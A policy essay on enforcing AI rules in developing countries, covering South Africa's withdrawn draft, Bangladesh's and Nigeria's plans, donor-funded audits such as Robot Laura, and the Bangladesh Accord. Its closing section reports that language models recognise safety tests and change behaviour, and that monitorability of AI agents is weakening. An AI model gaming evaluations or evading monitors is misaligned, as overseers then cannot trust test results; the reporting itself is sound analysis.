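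Nothing published so far suggests that a firm or politician arranged the errors. They seem to result from a lack of state capacity, made worse by haste. They still matter for enforcement, because the department that drafted the policy would also have had a large part in setting up the AI regulator. Its officials did not check whether the articles they cited existed, and checking a supplier's test report is much harder.

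The replacement is late. In June the department planned to send a new draft to the cabinet by November 2026 and publish it in January 2027. Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that by October the target for reaching the cabinet had slipped to March 2027. The draft will be published for comment only after that. On 24 November TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported that the officials rewriting the policy had told a parliamentary committee they had no mandate to brief it. The committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act.

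Keeping the draft private prevents outsiders from seeing who is influencing the text while it is easiest to change. Cabinets often do this, so the secrecy is not evidence of anything improper.

Neither the AI commission nor the ethics board exists. South Africa's closest equivalent to an AI regulator is the Information Regulator, which enforces the data protection law. That law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. The Information Regulator answers to parliament rather than to a minister, and in 2023 it fined the justice department R5 million after a data breach. Its maximum fine is R10 million, which would be small compared with a contract the size of Transnet's.

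### Would the new bodies have repeated the old pattern?

Adams argues that the invented references were the wrong reason to withdraw the policy, because the draft had worse faults that could survive in the next version. The clearest example is the ethics board, since the draft put off deciding whether it would be a public entity under government influence or a more independent non-profit company with some public money. Adams thinks a board without enforcement powers would end up certifying whatever the government deployed. If the executive could also cut its funding, the board would have good reason not to object.

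Adams proposes giving civil society a majority of the board's seats and the government at most a quarter, and allowing only a two-thirds vote of the board to remove a member. These rules would have made a takeover like Eskom's harder, since nobody outside the board could have dismissed its members. But Adams does not say who would choose the civil society members. A minister with that power could fill the board with friendly organisations without breaking any of the three rules.

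The second fault is that the draft policy did not address where government AI systems come from, or whether a few suppliers might end up running essential services. A single supplier whose software served the police, the tax service and border control would have influence over all three, so a patron would not need to place a loyalist in each. Adams adds that such systems are cheap to adopt but very expensive to leave, as Kenya may find with an insurance system it does not own.

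The National Treasury was writing new rules for public purchasing at the same time. Its Draft General Public Procurement Regulations, open for comment until 15 June 2026, contained no provisions on AI. According to Adams, regulation 14 would allow a government body to buy AI from a single vendor without minimum terms on matters such as control of the data. Different departments wrote the two drafts without coordination, and the comment periods were due to end five days apart. Adams suggests that the government could set minimum terms through a procurement policy for AI, which would need no new legislation.

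Minimum terms would help an honest official refuse a bad contract, but they would have done less to stop Transnet's managers, who were already breaking rules. Adams's proposals on who can appoint and dismiss the overseers therefore matter more than the proposed contract clauses.

Adams's remaining proposal is to require organisations to notify the AI commission before they train very large models. The commission would learn little from this in a country that mainly uses AI rather than training it. A public register of the AI systems each department uses would be more helpful. The claim that the draft reproduced early forms of the conditions for an AI-assisted seizure of power also goes too far. Leaving a supplier's role undefined is a weakness, but it is much less serious than a government workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader.

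### Bangladesh: seven bodies and borrowed officials

Bangladesh's plan is more ambitious. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) describes a national AI policy with seven regulatory bodies, mandatory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an independent oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, write that the government released the policy in early 2026, but the state news agency BSS reported in July that it was still being prepared (*Bangladesh formulating human-centric national AI Policy*, 2026). The paper therefore probably describes a draft, and the details may change.

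Someone has to write each impact assessment, and someone who understands the system has to check it. Chowdhury and Das expect the new bodies to start with officials on temporary assignment from other ministries, not specialists. The proposed National Data Governance Authority, for example, would probably begin with about a dozen officials from the government's Information and Communication Technology (ICT) Division, most of whom have no background in machine learning. This is a forecast, though Chowdhury and Das worked in that bureaucracy for years. Experts interviewed by the Bangla newspaper Naya Diganta for *দেশ বদলাবে নাকি বাড়াবে নতুন ঝুঁকি* likewise said that Bangladesh badly lacked the institutions and trained people to carry out the policy.

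Borrowed staff pose a problem of independence as well as training. An official on a temporary posting expects to return to the home ministry, which will decide their next job. If the ICT Division buys a system and one of its own officials, on loan to the regulator, has to review the assessment, a critical review could damage that official's career. In the enforcement condition, this lowers d, the chance that an honest finding gets reported, even if nobody pays a bribe.

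Tirole recommended keeping relationships between inspectors and the people they inspect short. A temporary posting serves that purpose only if the official then moves somewhere the supplier's friends have no influence. In Punjab, Pakistan, officials reported that politicians had pressured them over postings, even though the inspectors there did not come from the clinics they inspected.

Seven new bodies in Bangladesh would also have to share a small number of qualified people. The European Union's AI Office has about 140 staff, but only eight of the 27 member states had formally designated their national enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline, according to Chowdhury and Das. They recommend that Bangladesh have a single well-funded regulator covering two or three sectors, and that civil servants be trained before the government deploys AI systems. A single regulator would give a patronage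 network one target instead of seven, so the recommendation makes sense only if the government also protects appointments to that regulator from patronage. But weak bodies with overlapping duties would be easy to ignore, and a supplier could look for the most lenient one.

Other governments have promised AI policies and offices without fully funding them. Chowdhury and Das report that Rwanda estimated its AI policy would cost $76.5 million over five years and had raised $1.2 million, less than 2 percent, by 2023. As of April 2026, neither Rwanda nor Ghana had opened its promised Responsible AI Office, although Ghana had launched its strategy in 2023. Kimumwe, who writes for the African digital rights organisation CIPESA, found that Kenya estimated its AI strategy would cost 152 billion shillings but gave it no dedicated money in the 2026/27 budget. Kimumwe adds that African data protection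 authorities often lack secure funding and answer to political appointees rather than to parliament. AI regulators could face the same problems, since many governments are basing them on data protection law.

### Nigeria's bill

Nigeria is closest to a binding AI law. Its National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill is mostly about electronic records and signatures, but it also covers AI. TechTrendsKE's *Nigeria steps into AI regulation* reports that the bill would require annual impact assessments for high-risk systems and let the regulator suspend systems that break the rules. It would cap fines at 10 million naira (roughly $7,000) or 2 percent of the offender's Nigerian revenue.

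The bill had reached its third reading in July 2026. Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, said it would become law within weeks, according to THISDAYLIVE's *‘National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks’* (2026). It does not appear to have become law by early December. Salisu said the bill would apply to public institutions as well as private firms, and to providers based abroad. That is unusually broad, since governments often exempt their own systems.

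The fines are probably too small to matter to many suppliers. If the higher of the two caps applies, a company that earns 1 billion naira a year in Nigeria would face a maximum fine of 20 million naira. With the figures from the earlier example (p = 0.5, d = 0.8 and s = 0.8), its expected penalty would be 6.4 million naira, or about $4,500. Thorough testing of a high-risk system could easily cost more. A ministry has no revenue in the ordinary sense, so its fine might never exceed $7,000, and it would pay that from public money.

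The power to suspend a system is a much stronger threat, but it would be hard to use against a system that millions of people rely on. A Kenyan judge declined to strike down the health insurance scheme partly for that reason.

Nigeria's likely enforcer is the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), a federal agency under the communications ministry whose head is appointed by the president. NITDA also promotes the technology industry and helped prepare the national AI strategy, so it might have to suspend systems whose adoption it had encouraged. Any regulator would also have difficulty with staffing. TechTrendsKE points out that public bodies cannot easily match private salaries for people who can audit an AI system, and predicts that regulators will respond mainly to incidents that attract attention. If so, a well-connected supplier might be able to avoid enforcement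 just by keeping its failures out of the news.

Nigerian lawyers are doubtful as well. Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, surveyed 27 lawyers online in 2024 and then held a discussion with seven more, from finance, insurance and other industries. Respondents complained of weak enforcement and regulators who knew too little. "You cannot regulate what you do not understand," one of them wrote. Okoro and colleagues note that Nigeria has struggled to enforce its environmental, cybersecurity and intellectual property laws, and that the agencies may lack the will as well as the resources. A lawyer at a financial technology company said the firm relied heavily on AI but had no formal policy for it.

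The study records opinions rather than enforcement. The 27 lawyers were volunteers from a WhatsApp group of about 400 who had all joined the bar between 2005 and 2007, and people worried about AI were probably more likely to answer. They also spent more time on ignorance than on interference, so the study provides little evidence about patronage. Its most useful evidence is that people who advise companies do not expect regulators to notice much, and a client who hears that from a lawyer will put a low value on p.

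### Google and the Nigerian strategy

The dispute over Nigeria's 2025 national AI strategy concerns who influenced its development. Chowdhury and Das write that a Google report guided the strategy and recommended that the government put cloud services first, which would benefit Google's cloud business. Citing the journal Just Security, they add that Google committed $2.1 million to the strategy's development. In their view, calling this "multi-stakeholder collaboration" does not remove the conflict of interest.

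There are reasons to be careful with this account. The ministry also consulted widely while it prepared the strategy, and held a workshop for more than a hundred experts, many of them Nigerian researchers. Google's publicly announced grants in Nigeria have mostly paid for training, which raises fewer concerns than paying for drafting. A cloud-first policy could also be sensible because government data centres are expensive to build and run. The strategy is not binding, and the bill went separately through the National Assembly, where Salisu's committee amended it several times.

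Still, a strategy influences what ministries buy. If it leads officials to write tenders that only a large foreign cloud company can win, Google or one of its few rivals will gain without bribing anyone. In the alleged scheme at Albania's IT agency, favoured firms also dictated criteria, but secretly and with payments. Nigeria could reduce the suspicion by publishing who funded each stage of the work, who wrote each draft and which company suggestions it accepted.

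Foreign aid raises a milder form of the problem. Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh all worked with Germany's development agency, GIZ, and the UN's education, science and culture agency, UNESCO. Neither agency sells AI systems, so neither has Google's motive. But a donor's experts may design a regulator for a budget and staff the country lacks, which encourages the isomorphic mimicry that Pritchett and colleagues described.

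### Are unenforceable rules worse than none?

Chowdhury and Das argue that a rule nobody can enforce does harm because it makes citizens think they are protected, investors think a working regulator exists, and governments look prepared for AI. Such rules are common. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Rachel Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 countries up to September 2025. It found evidence that governments were implementing only 45 percent of AI frameworks in the Global South, and 78 percent of the frameworks there were non-binding. Only 28 of the 135 countries had independent oversight bodies.

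Nobody seems to have measured whether such documents make people feel safer. The Nigerian lawyers thought that few people outside the elite followed the debate about AI, and people who have never heard of a policy cannot be misled by it. Officials, donors and investors are more likely to be misled because they read these documents.

The argument for early rules is that courts and campaigners can use them before the regulator is ready. Kenya's High Court enforced the data protection law's impact assessment duty against the Huduma identity card when the law was less than two years old and the country's first data commissioner had been in office for under a year. Okoro and colleagues mention that Nigeria's data protection authority fined a large bank hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2024 under a law passed the year before.

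Both examples rest on statutes. A judge can enforce a duty in an act of parliament, but a policy or strategy rarely gives anyone a right to sue. A Nigerian act with annual impact assessments could be useful even with weak inspectors, especially if the assessments were public. Bangladesh's policy would be much less useful until a law made its assessments compulsory. Until then, the warning from Chowdhury and Das applies more strongly to it. They do not recommend waiting, however, because the harm from unregulated AI is already happening.

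Somebody also has to bring a case, as the Katiba Institute did in Kenya. Chowdhury and Das note that the people most exposed to harm, such as informal workers and rural women, are the least likely to invoke their rights. A short law that lets such groups sue and requires the government to disclose which AI systems it uses would probably do more good than a long one that creates seven offices. Fewer than one in five countries in the index require that disclosure.

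### Capture before the first inspection

There is no proof that a patronage network has shaped the AI rules of South Africa, Bangladesh or Nigeria. But the Zondo record shows that capture can happen while officials are still designing the rules and the regulators. The chair of Transnet's new purchasing committee was in place before the committee approved the locomotive purchase, and Bain was discussing how to reorganise the tax service before it had the contract.

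The measures that worked in the experiments cannot correct a rule written to favour someone. Gujarat's back-checks could expose dirty plants only because the legal limit was strict enough to catch them. A supplier with friends in the ministry could have its product left off an AI law's high-risk list, and would then not need to bribe an inspector.

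## Audits required by development funders and foreign buyers

Officials who can bend an AI law in a supplier's favour have less influence over development banks and foreign buyers, which can write safety requirements into their own contracts and withhold money from anyone who ignores them. Clothing companies did this for factory safety in Bangladesh after 2013. Development funders, meaning the banks, aid agencies and foundations that pay for many public projects in poorer countries, have only occasionally paid for audits of AI systems.

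### Fewer than twenty audits in ten years

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, a paper from the AI auditing group Eticas, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) searched for published audits of AI systems already in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They excluded developers' checks on their own products. They found fewer than twenty audits and assessments from the past decade, or ten to fifteen on the strictest definition, and none of the full audits was in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. In Latin America alone, a 2024 paper by Sebastián Smart documented 234 algorithms in the public sector.

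The search probably missed some audits, especially those in local languages. It also excluded journalism, so it did not count the reconstruction of Kenya's insurance formula. But even if the true number were twice as high, most public algorithms would still have had no outside check.

Some of the audits on the list happened without the operator's cooperation. In Argentina, a court ordered technical experts to examine the facial recognition system that Buenos Aires used to find fugitives. The law restricted the system to people on the fugitive list, but the experts found that users had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on it. A judge declared the system unconstitutional. Outsiders without a court order have a harder time getting access. Amnesty International, for example, could not get access to a system it tried to audit in the Indian state of Telangana, which matches people's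 records across welfare databases.

Eticas did three of the audits itself, all with the cooperation of a funder or government. Only one of the three reports is public.

### Robot Laura: the published audit

Robot Laura is a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to get worse. It uses vital signs, age, sex and a few facts about the hospital stay to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, commissioned Eticas to audit the system. According to the IDB's blog, the company that makes Laura took part voluntarily.

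The IDB published the full report as *Robô Laura* (2021). The auditors compared Laura's predictions with what happened to 2,874 patients at one hospital in southern Brazil. Laura flagged 31.2 percent of the men as likely to die, but 17.4 percent died. For women the figures were 26.2 and 12.3 percent. The auditors thought the makers had probably chosen to raise too many alarms in order to miss few deaths. Laura missed 5 to 6 percent of deaths.

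The auditors' main warning was that Laura underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39, and they advised hospitals to tell their staff. The report's figures for younger patients show how much evidence supported the warning.

| | Men 18–39 | Women 18–39 | Men 40–59 | Women 40–59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 20 | 12 | 60 | 52 |
| Deaths Laura missed | 1 (5.0%) | 1 (8.3%) | 2 (3.3%) | 4 (7.7%) |
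| Patients Laura flagged | 28 | 28 | 102 | 114 |
| Flagged patients who died | 19 (67.9%) | 11 (39.3%) | 58 (56.9%) | 48 (42.1%) |

Laura missed one death among the younger women and one among the younger men. The rates differ only because fewer of the women died. Adding the older group gives 5 missed deaths out of 64 for women and 3 out of 80 for men, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The last row of the table shows a bigger difference. When Laura flagged a woman under 40, it was right 39.3 percent of the time, compared with 67.9 percent for a man of the same age. A flagged patient who survives is a false alarm, so the figure suggests that Laura overestimates the risk of many younger women, though the auditors treated this too as a sign that it underestimates women's risk. Overestimates could still do harm, because staff who see many false alarms for one group may stop taking them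 seriously, but they would need a different warning from the one the auditors recommended.

Anyone can make this correction because the IDB published the counts. A hospital could also repeat the test on its own patients, which would be much more informative than a result based on 32 deaths at one site.

### The audit that nobody released

Eticas's second audit examined a more sensitive system, which a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children on the risk that their rights would be violated. Eticas did the audit for the ministry responsible for family policy, at the request of the international institution that had funded the system. It delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the report never published it. Because Eticas had promised confidentiality, Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the findings without naming the country or the funder.

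The system closely resembles Chile's Child Alert System, which Valderrama (2021) describes in *The Child Alert System* for the digital rights group Derechos Digitales. Both systems drew on 280 variables and data on 3.9 million children. Chilean officials told Valderrama that the government had used IDB money to hire Eticas to audit it. The match is an inference that Eticas has not confirmed.

The developers' main figure was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.94. For a random child whom the authorities later separated from their family and a random child whom they did not, the model would give the first child the higher score 94 percent of the time. Random guessing would produce an AUC of 0.5.

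A caseworker needs to know something else, namely how many of the children in danger get an alert. The system suggested alerts for the 5 percent of children with the highest scores, and at that cut-off it detected 73 percent of the children who were later separated. About 3 in every 1,000 children were. Applied to all 3.9 million, these rates give roughly the following numbers:

- 11,700 children separated from their families
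- 8,500 of them with an alert and 3,200 without one
- 195,000 alerts in total, of which about 1 in 23 went to a child who was later separated

Both the 0.94 and the 73 percent can be correct because the AUC measures ranking across every possible cut-off, including many that no office would use. Strictly, the AUC does not depend on how common separations are, though Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that their rarity inflates it. Their rarity does make the AUC a poor guide to a caseworker's work, because even a small rate of false alarms among millions of children produces far more false alerts than true ones.

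The model still did far better than chance, since alerts for a random 5 percent of children would have reached only 5 percent of those later separated. But a caseworker who heard "94 percent accurate" might ignore a child without an alert, so Eticas advised the ministry to give its staff the detection rate instead.

The auditors also found that the model was meant to find children whose rights were at risk, but instead estimated how likely the state was to take a child away. The developers had tried five targets and chosen the one the model predicted best. Many children suffer serious abuse without the authorities ever removing them, so the model tended to find children who resembled past cases. A child with a relative who had been through the child protection agency was almost nine times more likely to get a high score. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data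 included none.

Valderrama obtained the Chilean developers' report, which gives detection rates of 69 to 78 percent for the all-ages model, depending on the age group, and an AUC of about 0.94. It also explains why older teenagers were left out. The developers needed two years of follow-up before a child turned 18, and they assumed that older teenagers faced much the same risks as those aged 14 and 15. But the report did not give the false alarm rate, and the ministry would not tell Valderrama how the model was performing in use.

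The consequences for families may have been mild. In Chile, an alert led to an offer of help that parents could refuse, and by November 2020 only 57 percent of the children receiving help had come through the predictive model. A false alert could still upset a family that had not asked for help.

Eticas's auditors reported honestly to their clients, but that does little to raise d if the clients keep the reports to themselves. Eticas's third report, on an algorithm that matched job seekers with vacancies, is also unpublished. If the Chilean match is right, the IDB paid for two audits and published only the one of a private company that had volunteered. The other concerned a ministry in a country whose government borrows from the bank and owns part of it.

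Chile's transparency council asked 18 public bodies in 2026 about their automated systems, including any audits, and found gaps in the information they could provide, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026). The systems help to decide matters such as pensions, school places and subsidies.

### Conditions on the money

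Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose that funders make independent evaluation, paid for from the project budget, a condition of their grants and loans. The level of scrutiny would depend on how much power the system has over people, and evaluation would begin at the design stage and continue while the system is in use. With help from local communities, evaluators would measure what happened to the people the system scored or advised, as well as how the model did on tests. Most importantly, the contract would commit everyone to publication before anyone knew the findings, when a ministry has much less reason to refuse.

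The paper cites a precedent from medicine. In 2005 medical journal editors began to refuse to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and registrations at the main American registry tripled within two years. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57 percent before registration became mandatory to 8 percent afterwards. Other things changed over the same period, but such a large fall suggests that researchers had been choosing which results to report.

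Development funders can also get auditors access to the systems they fund. Eticas assessed thirteen AI systems in Africa, Asia and the Pacific for the German aid agency GIZ, including a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a tool that estimates coffee harvests in Uganda. The teams handed over their data, code and models, whereas Amnesty could not obtain such material in Telangana. Eticas found problems in every system, many of them cheap to fix at that stage. But teams gained no certificate, contract or further funding for fixing them, so repairs depended on the teams' goodwill.

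Eticas would profit if funders adopted the proposal. Its commercial arm sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. The paper discloses both facts, and they don't make the count of audits wrong, but they are a reason for caution about the argument that the shortage of audits is due to a lack of funding rather than capacity. The same paper calls state capacity the hardest constraint that Eticas meets in these countries. More funding could probably produce more auditors within a few years, but it would not make a ministry act on their findings.

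The proposal also doesn't specify who picks the auditor. If the project's managers hire one with project money, the auditor depends on the people it inspects, as in Gujarat before the reform. The funder could choose the auditor itself or draw one by lottery from an approved list, and could pay another team to repeat a sample of the tests.

Funders can also ignore problems. A bank that has lent money for a system looks bad if the system fails, and its staff want the next loan to go ahead. The funder may also be the supplier. In May 2026 the AI developer Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and other programmes in poorer countries. The partnership includes credits for using Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the ambition but point out that the vendor's own benchmarks would be used to judge systems that run on its models.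 They recommend independent evaluation for these systems too.

A funder can set conditions only on systems it funds. The consortium behind Kenya's health insurance system expects to recover its money from premiums and hospital claims, so a development bank's audit clause would not have covered it. If audit clauses became strict, some governments might choose suppliers that offer their own financing.

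### What the development banks require now

Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major funder that makes independent evaluation of AI systems a binding condition. They estimate that funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development, most of it through about a dozen institutions. A few policy changes could therefore affect a large share of the projects.

The World Bank has strict environmental and social standards for roads and dams, which require borrowers to hire independent specialists to assess the riskier projects and to publish the assessments. People harmed by a project can complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel, which investigates whether the Bank followed its policies. But the standards do not mention AI, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, so a family that a Bank-funded algorithm had wrongly cut off from benefits would have few specific rules to cite.

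The World Bank could change this in its next planned revision of the *Environmental and Social Directive/Procedure for Investment Project Financing* (2026), which sets out mandatory steps for applying the policy. The current version has been in force on an interim basis since 15 January 2026.

So far the World Bank has put more public effort into encouraging governments to use AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026) quotes the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, as saying that "AI has thrown developing economies a lifeline, and they should seize it." In October the Bank launched its first digital strategy. Paul's *World Bank launches first digital strategy to expand internet access* reports that it will offer countries shared computing capacity for AI, starting in Africa and Latin America. But the Bank's *How are governments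 using AI?*, a survey of 60 economies, found that officials' access to AI tools was outpacing formal guidance and that weak oversight was a persistent problem.

The IDB has done more on audits, though mostly through advice. Its *Algorithmic Audit for Decision Making or Decision Support Systems* explains how to check such systems for hidden risks. The Pan American Health Organization's *AI-GUARD Tool*, developed with the IDB, helps health bodies assess an AI project's risks, human oversight and possible bias before they start using it. Neither appears to oblige borrowers to do anything. The IDB's blog post on Laura argued that audits should be required for systems that directly affect people's welfare.

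The IDB's new access-to-information policy has more force. La Nación's *Proyectos financiados por el BID deberán ajustarse a nuevas reglas de acceso* (2026) reports that bodies running IDB-funded projects, including the Paraguayan ministry in charge of a digital government programme, must change their procedures to comply with it. The policy could help an outsider request an audit report, but it is weaker than a promise to publish one, because someone has to know the report exists before asking for it.

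The development banks also ban firms that commit fraud or corruption, and they could extend these bans to suppliers that skip safety tests. At present, such a supplier can be banned only if it lies about the tests. Since 2010 the World Bank, the IDB and three other banks have generally honoured each other's bans. A minister cannot cancel a ban, and a banned firm can lose business in dozens of countries.

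### The Bangladesh Accord

Foreign clothing companies have gone further than any AI funder. On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Its owner, a local figure in the ruling party's youth wing, had added floors without proper permission. The day before the collapse, cracks appeared and an engineer called the building unsafe. The shops and the bank on the lower floors closed, but factory managers ordered their workers back in.

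Some of the factories in the building had passed audits for Western buyers' voluntary codes of conduct. The auditors had checked matters such as working hours and fire exits, and said that assessing the building's strength was not part of their job. The government was unlikely to act firmly against the garment industry, which earned most of the country's export income. By common estimates, about one in ten members of parliament owned garment factories.

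Within weeks, clothing companies and two global trade union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract that ran for five years. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and it covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers. It worked as follows:

1. The companies paid into a common fund according to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each.
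2. The fund hired engineers, who inspected every factory for fire, electrical and structural dangers. Neither the factory nor any single buyer chose the inspector.
3. The Accord published the inspection reports and a repair plan for each factory.
4. A factory that refused to make repairs got warnings and then lost the business of every company in the Accord.
5. The companies had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs, for example through loans or better prices.
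6. If a company broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the award.

The unions brought arbitration cases against two companies in 2016, and both settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at its suppliers.

By 2018 factories had fixed about 85 percent of the safety faults found in the first inspections, and by 2020 more than 90 percent. These rates count each fault once, so a missing exit sign counts as much as a weak column. Most factories finished late, and expensive work such as fire alarms and structural strengthening took longest. More than a hundred factories lost their Accord customers because they made too little progress.

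Factories did not join the Accord at random, so its effect is uncertain. Factories under a government programme had reportedly made well under half of their repairs by 2018. But those factories were generally smaller and sold to less demanding buyers, so they would probably have had less money for repairs whoever inspected them.

The Accord solved several of the problems seen in the earlier cases. A common fund paid the inspectors, as in Gujarat's reform, and publishing the reports made them hard to suppress. The penalty was the loss of foreign orders, which no Bangladeshi politician could restore. The Accord raised s, the chance of punishment, by moving the decision to punish out of the country.

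### Boudreau's experiment on safety committees

*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), by the economist Laura Boudreau, used a lottery to test enforcement by buyers. Boudreau worked with a group of mostly North American companies that had formed their own alliance instead of joining the Accord. Bangladeshi law already required larger factories to have a safety committee of workers and managers, but many committees existed mainly on paper.

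Boudreau randomly chose which of 84 garment factories the buyers' alliance would enforce this law in first. The alliance trained the committees in those factories, checked that they met and did their work, and could report failures to the buyers. Compliance with the law improved significantly compared with the other factories. Objective measures of safety improved slightly, with no detectable loss of productivity, wages or jobs. The gains came mainly from factories that were already better managed.

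The experiment is stronger evidence than the Accord's repair rates because it used a lottery, but it tested a much milder measure and ran for months rather than years. It suggests that outsiders can make a neglected local law work. Where data protection law requires an impact assessment, as Kenya's does, a funder could do something similar for AI by refusing to pay until the government has completed it. But the results for badly managed factories suggest that a weak ministry might complete the assessment without making the system much safer.

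### When the outsider leaves

Factory owners objected to foreign inspectors who could end their business, and some went to court. After one such case, Bangladesh's High Court ordered the Accord's Dhaka office to close at the end of November 2018. Appeals delayed the closure, and in 2019 the Accord agreed with the factory owners' association to hand over its work. On 1 June 2020 a new local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections and most of the staff. (RMG stands for ready-made garments.)

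Factory owners had no seats on the Accord's governing committee, but they hold a third of the seats on the council's board, alongside the buyers and the unions. Labour groups warned that this would weaken enforcement because owners would help run the inspections of their own factories. However, many of the foreign companies signed a new binding agreement in 2021 and renewed it in 2023, so they must still drop suppliers that fail the council's inspections. No study with a comparison group shows whether inspections have become less strict since the handover.

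Outside enforcement works through money and contracts that the local network does not control, so its influence lasts only as long as the money does. AI funders have less leverage than the clothing companies, which placed new orders every season and could withdraw them at any time. A development loan pays out over a few years, but the algorithm may go on scoring people for a decade. AI developers may keep their influence for longer than a lender because they can attach terms to the use of their models. A funder could keep some influence by holding back the final payment until an independent team has tested the system in use and published the results, and by refusing a ministry's next digital loan if the tests stop.

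## How inspecting an AI system differs from inspecting a road or a clinic

None of the experiments on roads, factories and clinics involved an AI system. Their findings about motives should still apply, since an auditor who depends on a firm for future work has the same reason to lie about its software as about its emissions. Their findings about inspection may not apply, because an engineer can dig up a road to check it, but an AI system may change after the inspector leaves, and some models behave differently during a test. In other ways, software is easier to check than a road.

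### Change after approval

When a village team in Indonesia laid too little gravel on a road, engineers could still find the shortfall later by digging. An AI system can change overnight without leaving any visible trace. The agency that runs it can rewrite its instructions or change the score at which it sends an alert, and a company on another continent can replace the underlying model. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that foreign companies develop, host and update most of the consumer AI systems on record in Latin America and the Caribbean, so local users may not know that anything has changed.

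The difference is one of degree, because a factory can also switch off its filters once the auditor has gone. But software is quicker and cheaper to change, and honest suppliers change it all the time to fix faults. A system can also get worse without being changed. Kenya's premium formula, for example, was based on a 2021 survey, so it would have become less accurate even if it had been perfect at first.

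An approval has to name a specific version of the AI system. If the agency holds the files, an inspector can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and compare it at the next visit. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the inspector has to repeat the same test questions and check whether the answers have changed. The rules also have to define which changes need a new approval, or suppliers would have to wait for an inspector before fixing a security hole. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", and the supplier is normally the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

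### Harm spread over many decisions

A patient in Punjab who found no doctor at the clinic knew that something was wrong, but a Kenyan family whose premium is too high cannot tell from the bill whether the formula has misjudged its income.

People whom a system overlooks have even less chance of noticing its errors. The Latin American child-welfare model that Eticas audited rated citizen children as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many migrant children had no national identity number, so the records probably missed them. They may well have been in more danger, but families don't complain about alerts they never received. The developers had also left indigenous status out of the model. Indigenous children still got higher scores than others, and the omission mainly meant that nobody could monitor the gap from the model's own data.

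Olken's engineers needed ten holes to inspect a road, but an auditor needs many more cases to measure a gap in an AI system's error rates between groups. Suppose a hospital system misses 8 percent of deaths among women and 5 percent among men. By the usual statistical standards, an auditor would need about a thousand deaths in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The audit of Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital system, had 12 deaths among women under 40.

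### Suppliers abroad, few testers at home

Kenya's Ombudsman could order the Social Health Authority to disclose its formula because the Authority is a Kenyan public body, but the same order to a company in another country might have no effect. An academic centre on another continent helped develop the child-welfare model. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe cases where the documentation is in one country, the training process in a second and the affected children in a third. In such cases, each party can truthfully say that the duty belongs to someone else.

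Foreign suppliers are not necessarily free of local politics either. A foreign company that works with local partners, as in Kenya's insurance consortium, can have political connections in the capital while its records remain out of inspectors' reach.

Few people can test these systems, even in rich countries. A UK government study in 2024 counted 524 firms that sold checks on AI systems, known as AI assurance, but only 84 specialised in it. In a survey of people who described themselves as algorithm auditors, only 37 percent had ever taken part in an audit. Kenya's clinic inspections show that a small, well-trained team can still make a difference. But those inspectors had a checklist that suited Kenyan clinics, whereas most AI test sets are in English or a few other widely used languages. Researchers who tested commercial face and speech recognition services in India found that the ones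 that did well on Western tests did much worse with Indian faces and voices, so a competent inspector using the Western tests would have passed them.

### Models that recognise a test

Software can behave differently during an inspection. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and clean their exhaust properly only during the test. The fraud became public in 2015, after university researchers measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

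Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, can recognise tests without being programmed to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this evaluation awareness when a model changes its behaviour as a result. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) describes work by the lab Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that could recognise tests.

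Overseeing models after approval may also be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK institute, tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent misbehaving. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

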